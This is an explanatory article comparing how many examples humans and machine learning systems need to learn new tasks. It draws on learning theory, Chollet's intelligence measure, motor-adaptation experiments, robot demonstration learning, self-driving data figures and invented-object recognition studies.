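# Human and machine sample efficiency, and why people learn newly invented tasks from few examples

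## What counts as a sample, and how learning speed is compared

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and on many tasks people are far more sample-efficient than machines. A teenager learns to drive in tens of hours. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data to train their self-driving cars.

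A sample is one unit of experience that a learner gets from the world, such as a labelled photograph, a practice trial, a move in a game or a word. The usual explanation of why people learn from so few samples combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true. The first is that people need fewer samples than artificial neural networks do. The second is that this holds even for tasks invented too recently for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. The third is that people need fewer because a brain changes its own connections while it solves a problem, whereas a language model's connections stay fixed in ordinary use.

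Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, made the argument about invented tasks in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He conceded that evolution may have done a lot to prepare people for vision, hearing and locomotion. But people's distant ancestors didn't do algebra or write software, so if people learn these reliably too, that suggests they "might have just better machine learning, period". The argument about connections is more tentative. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) raises the possibility that very rapid changes in the brain's wiring let it update its understanding of a task after a few examples.

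### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the products, and passes on a result. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these connection strengths, called weights, which store what the network has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers of a network that processes images might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

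Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The network produces an output for an example, a formula (the loss) scores how wrong the output is, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss shrinks. The update rule, as thogiti, in *The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a blog essay, writes it out, is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; x_t)$$

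$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the current example and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ for the slope of the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size.

A network with a single weight $w$ that multiplies its input can learn to triple numbers from one example, with input 2 and output 6. Suppose $w$ starts at 0, the loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step moves $w$ to 0.24, so the network now answers 0.48. Each pass over the example removes 8 percent of the remaining error, so the network needs 56 passes to come within 1 percent of the right answer. A person who already assumes that the rule is "multiply by something" can find the answer with one division. A learning rate of 0.125 would also reach it in one step, but only because this network has nothing else to remember. In a large network, steps of that size would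 undo what other examples had taught, so engineers keep the steps small, and training takes many repetitions.

Most leading AI models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input most relevant to what they are processing. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Throughout pretraining, a language model's task is to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a particular purpose on a narrower set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images.

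In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from worked examples, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Sutskever told Patel that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution that can be graded, and that one grade then has to serve as the training signal for every step. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post of August 2025, estimates that a model learns roughly one bit per attempt. A student whose teacher explains why an attempt failed gets far more than one bit, so two learners can use the same number of samples and receive very different amounts of information.

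### Two meanings of inference

In a brain, the counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell signals to another. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and lasting change of this kind is called plasticity. A neural network also has plasticity during training, but usually not afterward. According to MIT's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a language model's weights are normally static once its developer deploys it. The model can still learn a task from a few examples in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it doesn't keep that knowledge for the next conversation.

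"Inference" often causes confusion because engineers and psychologists use the word differently. To an engineer, it means running a trained model on new data, which is how USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, defines it. A model that gives the name of a capital city it has memorised is doing inference in this sense. To a psychologist, inference means working out something that nobody has shown you.

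A standard laboratory case is transitive inference: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) built small networks in which some weights change during use, roughly as synapses do. They gave eight items a hidden ranking and trained the networks only on neighbours in that ranking, which make up 7 of the 28 possible pairs. They then froze the changeable weights and found that the networks could infer the order of pairs from the other 21.

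The experiment separates inference from lasting changes in connections, which happen together in ordinary life. The network's connections changed while it learned that A ranks above B, but stayed fixed while it judged A against C. Inference, in either the engineer's or the psychologist's sense, needs no lasting change in the connections. The claim that brains combine inference with plasticity is therefore quite specific. It implies that a person learning a new game works out the rules and stores them in the same minutes, whereas a deployed transformer only works them out.

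### Measuring how fast a learner learns

The most direct measure of learning speed is samples to criterion, the number of samples a learner needs to reach a level of skill fixed in advance, such as 90 percent correct. Plotting skill against samples gives a learning curve, which is useful because two learners' curves can cross. For example, one learner might reach 80 percent after 10 examples and never exceed 85, while another needs 1,000 examples to reach 80 percent but eventually reaches 99. The first learner is a hundred times as efficient if the criterion is 80 percent, but it never reaches a criterion of 90 percent, so no ratio can be calculated.

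Final accuracy, the level at which a learning curve flattens out, does not measure learning speed, and comparing systems by it favours slow learners. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, therefore asks researchers to compare systems at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. He does not accept a comparison of peak skill as a comparison of intelligence.

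What the test contains matters just as much, because a learner can score perfectly on practised cases by memorising them. Generalisation is performance on cases the learner has not met, like the 21 untrained pairs in the ranking task. Games need a further precaution, since a player who fails can start again. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) therefore counts only the actions a player takes in the first run of an unfamiliar game.

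The number of samples a learner needs depends on when the counting starts. A child who recognises other dogs after seeing one has learned from a single sample if counting starts with that dog, but as thogiti points out, the child had already spent years learning about objects, faces, movement and animals, and the word "dog" builds on that knowledge. Similarly, the networks that Levine and colleagues built learn a ranking of new items within one run of trials. Before that, gradient descent had tuned their weights, which then stayed fixed, over many such runs, each with new items in a new order, a procedure called meta-learning. The networks are quick learners if only the last run counts, but look much more like ordinary neural networks if all the runs do. The short count is right for asking how fast a prepared learner adapts, and the long one for asking how much experience the preparation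 took.

A learner can also generate its own experience. Robots practise in simulators, and a tennis player can rehearse a serve mentally before hitting one. These imagined samples take computing or thinking time but no contact with the world. Sutskever accepted that robots become dexterous after enough simulated training, but thought they were far from being able to pick up a new skill quickly in the real world, as a person does. A robot with ten real attempts behind it might have had ten million simulated ones, and a count of real samples would leave those out, which is a good reason to report both numbers. Chollet allows for this by treating efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as separate from efficiency in information.

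### Why prior knowledge cuts the number of samples

Learning theory formalizes the idea that a learner who knows more needs fewer samples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, traces the analysis to Leslie Valiant in 1984.

Suppose a learner must choose one rule from a finite list $H$ of candidates, or hypotheses, and that one rule on the list is exactly right. The learner gets $m$ random examples with correct labels and picks any rule consistent with them, meaning one that labels them all correctly (University of Illinois lecture notes). We want the chosen rule to be wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of future cases, and we accept a probability $\delta$ of failing to meet this target.

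Take a bad rule, one that errs on more than $\epsilon$ of cases. The chance that it gets a random example right is below $1-\epsilon$, and the chance that it gets $m$ of them right in a row is below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. The list holds at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

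$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that, with that many examples, the guarantee holds for any rule the learner picks that is consistent with them. We can therefore know that it holds without running the learner.

For example, suppose the cards in a deck vary in 20 yes-or-no features (red or not, striped or not, and so on), and a hidden rule sorts them into two piles. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05.

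A learner who knows that the rule depends on one feature has 40 candidates, since each feature can count for or against, and 134 examples are enough. If the learner knows only that the rule is some combination such as "red, striped and not round", each feature may be required, forbidden or irrelevant. That makes $3^{20}$ candidates, about 3.5 billion, but 500 examples are still enough. A learner who assumes nothing must consider every possible way of sorting the deck, which makes $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ candidates. The formula then gives 14.5 million examples, although the deck has only about a million different cards. This learner has no reason to put an unseen card in one pile rather than the other, so it can do little except work through the deck.

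Because the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, cutting billions of candidates down to forty saves only a few hundred examples. Nearly all the total saving comes from the much vaguer knowledge that the rule is some combination of features. If people learn quickly because of prior knowledge, it need not be detailed knowledge of the task.

For a rule with adjustable numbers, the size of the list depends on how many numbers there are and how finely the computer stores them. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) shows that with $D+1$ parameters of $b$ bits each, $\ln|H| = b(D+1)\ln 2$, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the bound guarantees learning with about 222 million examples. Real networks do much better, and image classifiers with tens of millions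 of weights have learned well from roughly a million photographs. Because the bound can be far above the number of examples a particular learner needs, a human-to-machine ratio calculated from it would be misleading.

Two of its conditions also matter for people. The first is that some rule on the list is exactly right. If none is, the class notes give a larger requirement, $\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$. The forty-rule learner then needs about 5,900 examples instead of 134, and is only guaranteed to come within 5 percentage points of the best rule available. The second condition is that the examples arrive at random. A learner who can choose which card to ask about needs only six to settle among the forty rules, because a well-chosen card eliminates half of those remaining. thogiti uses a baby dropping a spoon to make the same point, that acting on the world distinguishes explanations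 that passive watching would not.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet built this dependence on prior knowledge into a definition. Skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, the argument runs, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. Formally, over a range of tasks $T$:

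$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The threshold $\theta_T$ is the skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the learner to the threshold, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. The main part of the formula is the fraction. Its numerator is generalisation difficulty, which is high when the simplest solution to the training cases would need a lot of rewriting to work on new ones. Its denominator contains prior knowledge $P_T$ and experience $E_{T,C}$.

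Chollet measures all three in lengths of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long and the learner's starting state already supplies 600 of those bits, the learner's prior knowledge is 0.6. Experience is the relevant information that is still new to the learner at each step. In Chollet's example, two learners go through the same 100 training steps, so a simple count of exposure would be equal for both. One learns all it can in the first 10 steps, so only those count as its experience, while the slower learner needs all 100 and all of them count.

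No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as something to calculate. In practice, Chollet advises comparing only learners with similar prior knowledge. The puzzles that accompany the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are designed to require only knowledge that people have more or less from birth, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Each puzzle comes with a fixed handful of worked examples, 3.3 on average, and the score is how many puzzles the learner solves. This reverses samples to criterion, which sets a level of performance and counts the examples needed to reach it.

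In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition. Whether people learn from fewer samples than machines is a good question even if intelligence is defined differently.

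How much more sample-efficient people are than language models depends heavily on what counts as a sample. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. By that count, a person is 250,000 times as efficient as a language model trained on 50 trillion tokens. The essay puts everything the senses take in at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and at 50 billion the person is only 1,000 times as efficient.

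## How much practice people and robots need for motor skills

In studies of motor skills, an experimenter can set the task and count every attempt. The practice people need ranges from about 30 attempts for correcting a movement they already know to millions of steps for learning to walk.

### Correcting a familiar movement

In the usual experiment, a person slides a pen or handle toward a target and sees a cursor but not the hand. The experimenter then changes how the cursor responds, for example by rotating its path so that moving the hand straight ahead sends the cursor to one side. In *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* (Gastrock, ’t Hart and Henriques, 2024), 32 people learned to correct for a 30-degree rotation within 90 reaches. The experimenters had told half of them what the rotation was and how to counter it. That half compensated almost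 from the first reach, so a short explanation replaced much of the practice.

People learn to counter a force about as quickly. In *Savings in Human Force Field Learning Supported by Feedback Adaptation* (Mathew, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur, 2021), 16 people moved a robotic handle 15 centimetres forward while it pushed their hands sideways, harder the faster they moved. At first their paths bulged out to the side. Path length came 90 percent of the way to its final level after 29 trials in the group pushed one way and after 41 in the group pushed the other way.

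Researchers call this kind of learning adaptation. A person has a controller that maps what they see and want to commands for their muscles, and adaptation changes the controller's settings without replacing it. The evidence is an aftereffect, in which the hand keeps veering for a while after the rotation ends, in the direction that had corrected for it.

Adaptation is quick partly because there is little to learn. Someone adapting to a rotation has to find only one number, the angle. Adaptation is also limited in how much it can correct. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* (Yang, Cowan and Haith, 2021) reports that the involuntary part shifts a reach by only about 15 to 25 degrees, even when the rotation is much larger. People make up the rest by deliberately aiming somewhere other than the target.

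People also relearn a correction faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call savings. Mathew and colleagues switched the force off for 40 trials, until people's hands moved normally again, and then brought it back without warning. The two groups had needed 29 and 41 trials to adapt the first time, but needed only 7 and 23 the second time. Counting only the second session would therefore make the first group look about four times as efficient as it was when it first learned the same task. In *Individual Differences in Sensorimotor Adaptation Are Conserved Over Time*, volunteers still adapted better in the early trials after a week without practice.

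Part of what people retain from practice is a deliberate strategy. In *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects*, Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021) trained 24 people to reach for targets with a cursor that moved at a 45-degree angle to their hand, with 160 rotated reaches in each of two blocks. When the target was red, people were to make the cursor hit it however they could. When it was blue, they were to drop any strategy and reach straight for it, without seeing the cursor. By the end of the first block, their hands were 40.8 degrees off the target direction on red trials but only 17.3 degrees off on blue ones, so more than half of the correction was deliberate.

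In the second block, people corrected much faster on red trials, entirely because they remembered where to aim. The involuntary part of the correction, measured by the aftereffect, shrank by about 3.5 degrees.

The force experiment gave a different result. When the force returned, people did better on their first reach, with a path of 25.2 centimetres compared with 31.8 when they first encountered it. They did not know the force was coming and could not have planned for it, so Mathew and colleagues conclude that people's mid-reach corrections had improved. Both findings can be right, because a rotation is easier to counter with a conscious strategy than a sudden push is.

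### Building a new controller

Adaptation cannot handle some changes. If the cursor mirrors the hand, moving left when the hand moves right, small adjustments to the existing controller make the error worse, so the learner has to build a new one. Researchers call this de novo learning.

People can learn mirror-reversed reaching quickly. Gastrock and colleagues also gave their 32 participants 90 mirror-reversed reaches and found no clear evidence that people learned them more slowly than the rotation. With the mirror reversal, however, people differed more from one another, took longer to start each reach, and showed no aftereffect. In an online follow-up, participants who came back at least three days later still had the skill, and much of it carried over to the untrained hand.

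However, a reach to a fixed target leaves time to think, so someone could move as they normally do and aim at the mirror image of the target without learning a new skill. Yang and colleagues therefore had people follow a target that wandered unpredictably. Some of its movements repeated about twice a second, too fast for deliberate re-aiming. Ten people did this with a mirror reversal and ten with a 90-degree rotation. In a single session, they alternated between blocks of 150 ordinary reaches and blocks of eight 46-second tracking runs.

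By the end, the rotation group was compensating by 72.5 degrees and had an aftereffect of 32.4 degrees. The mirror group had learned to flip its movements and had almost no aftereffect, as expected if people had learned a new controller. No one became an expert in a single session, though. Much of the fall in tracking error came from people learning not to let the cursor stray far outside the area where the target moved, and the mirror group's reaches to fixed targets showed no clear learning curve.

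People need more practice when the controls are less familiar. In *De novo sensorimotor learning through reuse of movement components*, Gabriel, Mushtaq and Morehead (2024) had twenty people control a cursor with the electrical activity of two muscles, one that moves the right little finger outward and one in the left shin that lifts the foot. They practised tracing curves on five consecutive days, for about 3,600 trials according to the experiment's schedule, half of them with feedback. Their curves improved in timing and shape, but each person could already produce on the first day all the muscle outputs they used on the last. They had learned to choose better among commands they already had. This kind of prior ability is easy to overlook when a task looks entirely new.

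Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo (2026), in *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition*, studied a task closer to operating an unfamiliar machine. Their 16 participants steered a simulated arm with two handles, one for its shoulder joint and one for its elbow, and pushing the handles outward moved the arm's tip inward. Each person made 2,380 movements on the first day. At first they moved one hand, stopped, and then moved the other. By the end they moved both hands together, and the tip travelled in straighter lines. On the second day the experimenters added a sideways force, and people adapted to it much as they do with their own arms, so they could adjust the new skill after learning it.

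### Skills that take very many samples

Learning to walk takes far more practice than any of this. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed 12- to 19-month-olds at free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's report on the research, *Mini marathons*, gives 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day, exactly six times the hourly figures and so apparently based on six such hours a day. At that rate a toddler takes a million steps in about ten weeks.

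It isn't clear how many of those steps are necessary. Infants also grow bigger and stronger over the same months, and we can't tell from footage of free play how well a child would walk after half the practice. But even if nine in ten steps were unnecessary, infants would still need hundreds of thousands of them to learn a skill that evolution has had a very long time to prepare them for.

Infants also vary their steps, walking in short bouts along winding paths, often too irregularly to count as a steady gait. *Variety Wins* used simulated soccer-playing robots to test which kind of practice is best for learning to walk, since nobody could control how real infants practise. The results favoured varied practice.

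Adults also need long practice when the goal is precision. *Long-Term Motor Learning in the “Wild” With High Volume Video Game Data* (Listman, Tsay and colleagues, 2021) analysed 682,564 one-minute runs by 7,174 players of an aim-training program for shooting games. Players only had to point a mouse and click, so they knew what to do from the start. Their accuracy rose modestly, but the number of targets they hit per second kept climbing over as many as 100 days of play. They kept 40 to 60 percent of each day's gain until the next day, and half an hour of practice gave them 90 percent of the benefit available in a day. The late figures need some caution, because only 82 players were left by day 60, and people who are improving may be more likely to stay.

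These counts differ so much partly because people learn from different kinds of feedback. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes learning from errors, rewards, explicit strategies and repetition. A strategy can be taught in one sentence, such as "aim farther to the right". An error shows the direction and size of a mistake, whereas a reward shows only whether things went better or worse than expected. Repetition can sharpen a movement with very little feedback, but slowly. People learn quickly when an instruction or a single number solves the problem, and more slowly when they already know what to do and have to do it more precisely.

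People can learn a motor skill without remembering the practice. The same encyclopedia describes H.M., who could not form new long-term memories of events after brain surgery. Over three days, he improved normally at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although he never remembered having done the task before.

### Robots that start from a general model

Robots have often needed much more practice than people to learn motor skills. In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The neural network controlling the hand had learned from scratch by trial and error, over roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

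Many robots now start from a general model. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers pretrain it on recordings of many tasks, often made while people operated robots by remote control. Someone can then teach the robot a new task by fine-tuning the model on tens or hundreds of demonstrations.

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how far training on other tasks first can cut that number. They recorded 10,563 demonstrations of 60 tasks in which a two-armed robot works beside a person, handing things over, keeping out of the way or following gestures. They trained a copy of π0.5, an openly available model of this kind, on up to 100 demonstrations of each task except the six used for testing. They then fine-tuned this copy, and one without the extra training, on 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations of a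 new task.

When sorting waste alongside a person, the prepared copy did as well after 50 demonstrations as the unprepared copy did after 200. After 100, it did better than the unprepared copy did with any of the three numbers of demonstrations tested. In a second task, a person lifts objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. The unprepared copy never succeeded more than 45 percent of the time, even after 200 demonstrations, while the prepared copy reached 60 percent after 100. The difference on the shelf task is less reliable than it looks. Song and colleagues scored each model on 20 attempts in their main experiments, and if they did the same here, 45 and 60 percent are 9 and 12 successes.

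Preparation used up to 5,400 demonstrations from the other 54 tasks to save 150 on a new one, so it would reduce the total number of demonstrations recorded only after about 36 new tasks.

A robot can learn a task from a single demonstration if its designers build in more assumptions. Kamil Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2025 that they had taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of a demonstrator's time, with as little as one demonstration per task. Their system is built on the assumption that handling an object has two parts, lining up with it and then carrying out the action, and it reuses the stored demonstration that best fits the situation. This assumption greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, though it should help less with tasks that don't divide so neatly, such as dusting a shelf while somebody else clears it.

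*The data black hole at the center of AI* asserts, without citing a study, that anyone can learn to operate a random humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours. The claim is plausible, given how Howard and Alvarez-Hidalgo's participants did with a simulated arm in one day. But a remote operator already knows what a sorted pile of waste looks like and how to pick up a can. The operator only has to learn the controls, whereas the robot's model also has to learn the job.

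The two differ less in practice time than one might expect. The HABIT demonstrations last 56 seconds on average, so 50 of them take about 47 minutes and 200 take about three hours. The person has the advantage afterward, because someone who has learned the controls can load a dishwasher or fold a towel without seeing a demonstration on that robot, while the model generally needs a new batch of demonstrations for each new job. According to the essay, robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, even though developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

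### Learning to drive

Driving is the most familiar example of the gap between human and machine practice, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. The machine figures here come from an essay on the forum LessWrong, where its writer debated the subject with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software engaged. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 333 million for Tesla.

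A learner might have 30 hours of lessons. By the age of 16, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has also had about 93,000 hours of seeing, moving and watching traffic. (Young children sleep more than that allows, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

| | Hours at 30 mph | Compared with 30 hours of lessons | Compared with lessons plus waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 222,000 times | 72 times |
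| Tesla | 333 million | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

Counting all 16 years of the teenager's life shrinks both ratios by a factor of about 3,100. *The data black hole at the center of AI* includes those years in its estimate of at least a thousandfold gap. Tesla's mileage is consistent with that estimate, but Waymo's gives a much smaller gap.

Neither ratio is very reliable, because miles driven are not the same as training data. Mileage overstates the amount of training, since an hour on an empty highway adds almost nothing to what a car has already learned, and a company can keep the rare useful moments and discard the rest. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds 33 million hours, five times its total for real driving. People and driverless cars also have to meet different standards, since passing a driving test is much easier than running a taxi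 service with nobody at the wheel.

Roads also make learning easier for the teenager. Ethan Miller, in another online discussion of the 30-hour figure, points out that people have repeatedly redesigned roads, signs and licensing rules to suit human drivers. A blind person can't realistically learn to drive safely on these roads, however good their learning algorithm. A self-driving car has to cope with a system built around human eyesight and habits.

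According to the LessWrong essay, the car's computer probably explains much of the remaining gap. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion four-bit weights, and the driving network has to share that memory with everything else. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a company limited to a small network needs more miles of driving data to compensate. The essay rules out the lack of a good simulator as the explanation because Waymo and Tesla already train in learned simulators.

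This explains why a car's network might drive worse than a person, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the companies need so much data. A developer could train an enormous network on a modest amount of real driving, then use it to label as many simulated situations as a small network needs to train on. The car's computer would still limit how well the finished system drives, but it wouldn't determine how much real driving the developer has to collect.

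Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. He argues instead that no known general learning algorithm would become a competent driver after 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he says, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He also rejects the reply that such a system is possible today but too big for a car or too expensive to train.

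The strength of an argument from what nobody has done depends on how much incentive people have had to try, and in self-driving that incentive has been very strong. The essayist concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning models of the world that transfer to new situations, but doubts that Byrnes's approach would be easier even with the right algorithm.

The essayist also thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would have over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's on-board computer. If the two years means driving around the clock, it is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. Testing the prediction wouldn't require a car, since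 a network of any size can drive in a simulator from a data centre.

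## People and networks learning new objects and rules from the same examples

Comparisons of drivers and robots are hard to interpret because people and machines practised on different things. In other experiments, researchers invent objects or rules and teach them to people and neural networks from the same examples. People usually do better after the first few examples. Whether they stay ahead depends mostly on what the network could already do when the experiment began.

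A learner has a gap in sample efficiency, which some researchers call data efficiency, if it needs more examples than another learner to reach the same score on new cases. It has a gap in generalisation if it does well on the examples it practised but carries less of that performance over to new cases than the other learner does.

### The first few images of a new object

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, had 70 people learn to tell apart invented 3D objects, two at a time. On each trial, one of the two appeared for a fifth of a second, at a random size, angle and position against a random background. The person pressed one of two keys to say which object it was and immediately found out whether the answer was right. There were 64 pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each, and no image appeared twice, so people had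 to recognise each object in a view they hadn't seen.

This is the average learning curve:

| Images seen before the trial | Correct answers | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 65% | 41% |
| about 4 | 75% | 68% |
| about 6 | 78% | 76% |
| 99 | 87% | 100% |

On the first trial, people could only guess which key went with which object. After feedback on one image, they could work out the key for both, because if one object went with the left key, the other had to go with the right. They then had to judge whether the next image showed the same object from another angle. Someone who knew the answer 30 percent of the time and guessed otherwise would score 65 percent on average.

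Lee and DiCarlo report that people need about six images to reach 90 percent of their final accuracy. Because guessing alone gives 50 percent accuracy, people have made only about three-quarters of their improvement by then, and they gain the last nine points over more than 90 further trials. They averaged 82 percent over the whole session, which is 18 mistakes, only five more than if they had performed at their final level from the start. Accuracy on the hardest tenth of the object pairs averaged only about 65 percent.

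For comparison, Lee and DiCarlo used neural networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They froze each network and used one of its layers to turn an image into a list of numbers, $x$. A second stage held one set of weights, $w$, for each key, and the model chose the key that gave $x$ the larger weighted total. After feedback, the weights changed by

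$$w \leftarrow w + \beta x$$

where $\beta$ is a number that depends on the feedback. Roughly speaking, a right answer makes the model more likely to choose the same key for similar images, and a wrong answer makes it less likely. Only this second stage learned anything during the experiment.

Combining different layers with seven ways of calculating $\beta$ gave 2,408 models. All of them were less accurate than people over the first five trials, but many matched or beat people over the last few. The best model averaged 88 percent over the whole session, six points above the average person, though five people did better, averaging 92 percent. Because the learning curves cross, people need fewer examples to reach a low level of accuracy, and some models need fewer to reach a high one.

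The choice of layer accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in how closely the models resembled people, and the choice of learning rule for less than 0.1 percent. The features a learner already extracts from an image therefore seem to matter far more than how it updates. The evidence that the learning rule matters little is weaker, because the seven rules are similar. In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, an earlier version of the work, Lee and DiCarlo gave each rule the largest step size that guaranteed stability and did not look for a better one. Participants had to tell elephants from bears at least 85 percent of the time and then complete four practice tasks with other invented objects, so the human learning curve describes attentive people who knew the format well.

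In a second experiment, people saw only one image of each object, repeated over ten trials with feedback, and then had to recognise altered versions. Moving the object, rotating it within the picture plane, or changing its background or contrast barely affected their performance. Given the same single image, the models that had best matched people's learning curves did worse than people when the object changed size or the image was blurred, noisy or missing pixels. A learner that generalises poorly from each image needs more images when every test shows a new view, so weaker generalisation explains at least part of the models' early gap in data efficiency.

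### Networks that learn as fast but memorise more

Freezing most of a network is a handicap because the network can't adjust how it represents the new objects. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) fine-tuned their networks instead. They used three families of 3D objects, which they had created by simulating the growth and evolution of embryos. Members of a family resembled one another but shared no single defining feature.

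In each of six rounds, people and networks went through the same 36 training images with feedback, then classified 51 new images without it. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds. The six networks had already trained on ImageNet. They processed the training images four at a time, so each network adjusted its weights only 54 times during the experiment. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

| | Training images | New images |
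|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Three classic networks | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| Three newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% |

Huber and colleagues measure data efficiency as the rise in accuracy on new images per training image. People gained 42 percentage points over 216 presentations, about a fifth of a point per presentation, and the networks were about as efficient. Both people and networks were clearly better than chance by the second round.

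The difference was in what the researchers call the generalisation lag, the average gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones:

$$\Delta G = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\left(acc_{train,i} - acc_{test,i}\right)$$

$E$ is the set of rounds in which the learner did better than chance on the training images and its accuracy on new images had not yet started to fall. People's lag was 0.002, a fifth of a percentage point. The networks' lags ranged from 0.048 to 0.256, and they were not consistently smaller for larger networks or for those that classified ImageNet more accurately.

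Huber and colleagues conclude that people form knowledge they can generalise from the start, whereas networks first learn details of the training images and only later abstract from them. But a learner with a lag can still generalise well. The newer networks had lags of 5 to 26 points and still recognised more of the new images than people did. They had memorised nearly all the training images, while people still got a fifth of those wrong after seeing them six times. Someone who can't memorise 36 briefly flashed pictures will show almost no lag, however much or little they have understood. Memorising harmed some networks, whose accuracy on new images began to fall after the fourth round.

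The averages overstate how well both the people and the networks did. Huber and colleagues tested 12 people but analysed only seven, because one started above chance and four showed no clear improvement. For each network, they used the best round instead of the last.

### Learning from one example, or from fewer than one per category

Multiple-choice tests can't show what people think a category is after seeing one member of it. *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* describes a more open test, in which 17 people saw one invented shape at a time and drew new objects of the same kind. Each person drew 12 objects for each of eight shapes, for a total of 1,632 drawings. Another group compared these drawings with deliberate copies of the original shapes and, in 95 percent of trials, said the deliberate copy looked more like a copy, so the first group had not simply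 copied what they saw.

Another 15 people then sorted a sample of the drawings by the shape that had inspired them. They were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and 79 percent of the time for the drawings that looked least like the original. The people drawing had kept a shape's most distinctive parts and its overall character, straight-edged or curved, and changed the rest. When the researchers swapped the distinctive parts of two objects, the objects seemed to swap categories.

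The task has no right answer, so the 86 percent figure measures how much strangers agree about what makes a shape the kind of thing it is. No network did the task. This agreement helps people learn a category faster when someone with the same habits made it, as with most words and tools, but it would not help when the category follows some other principle.

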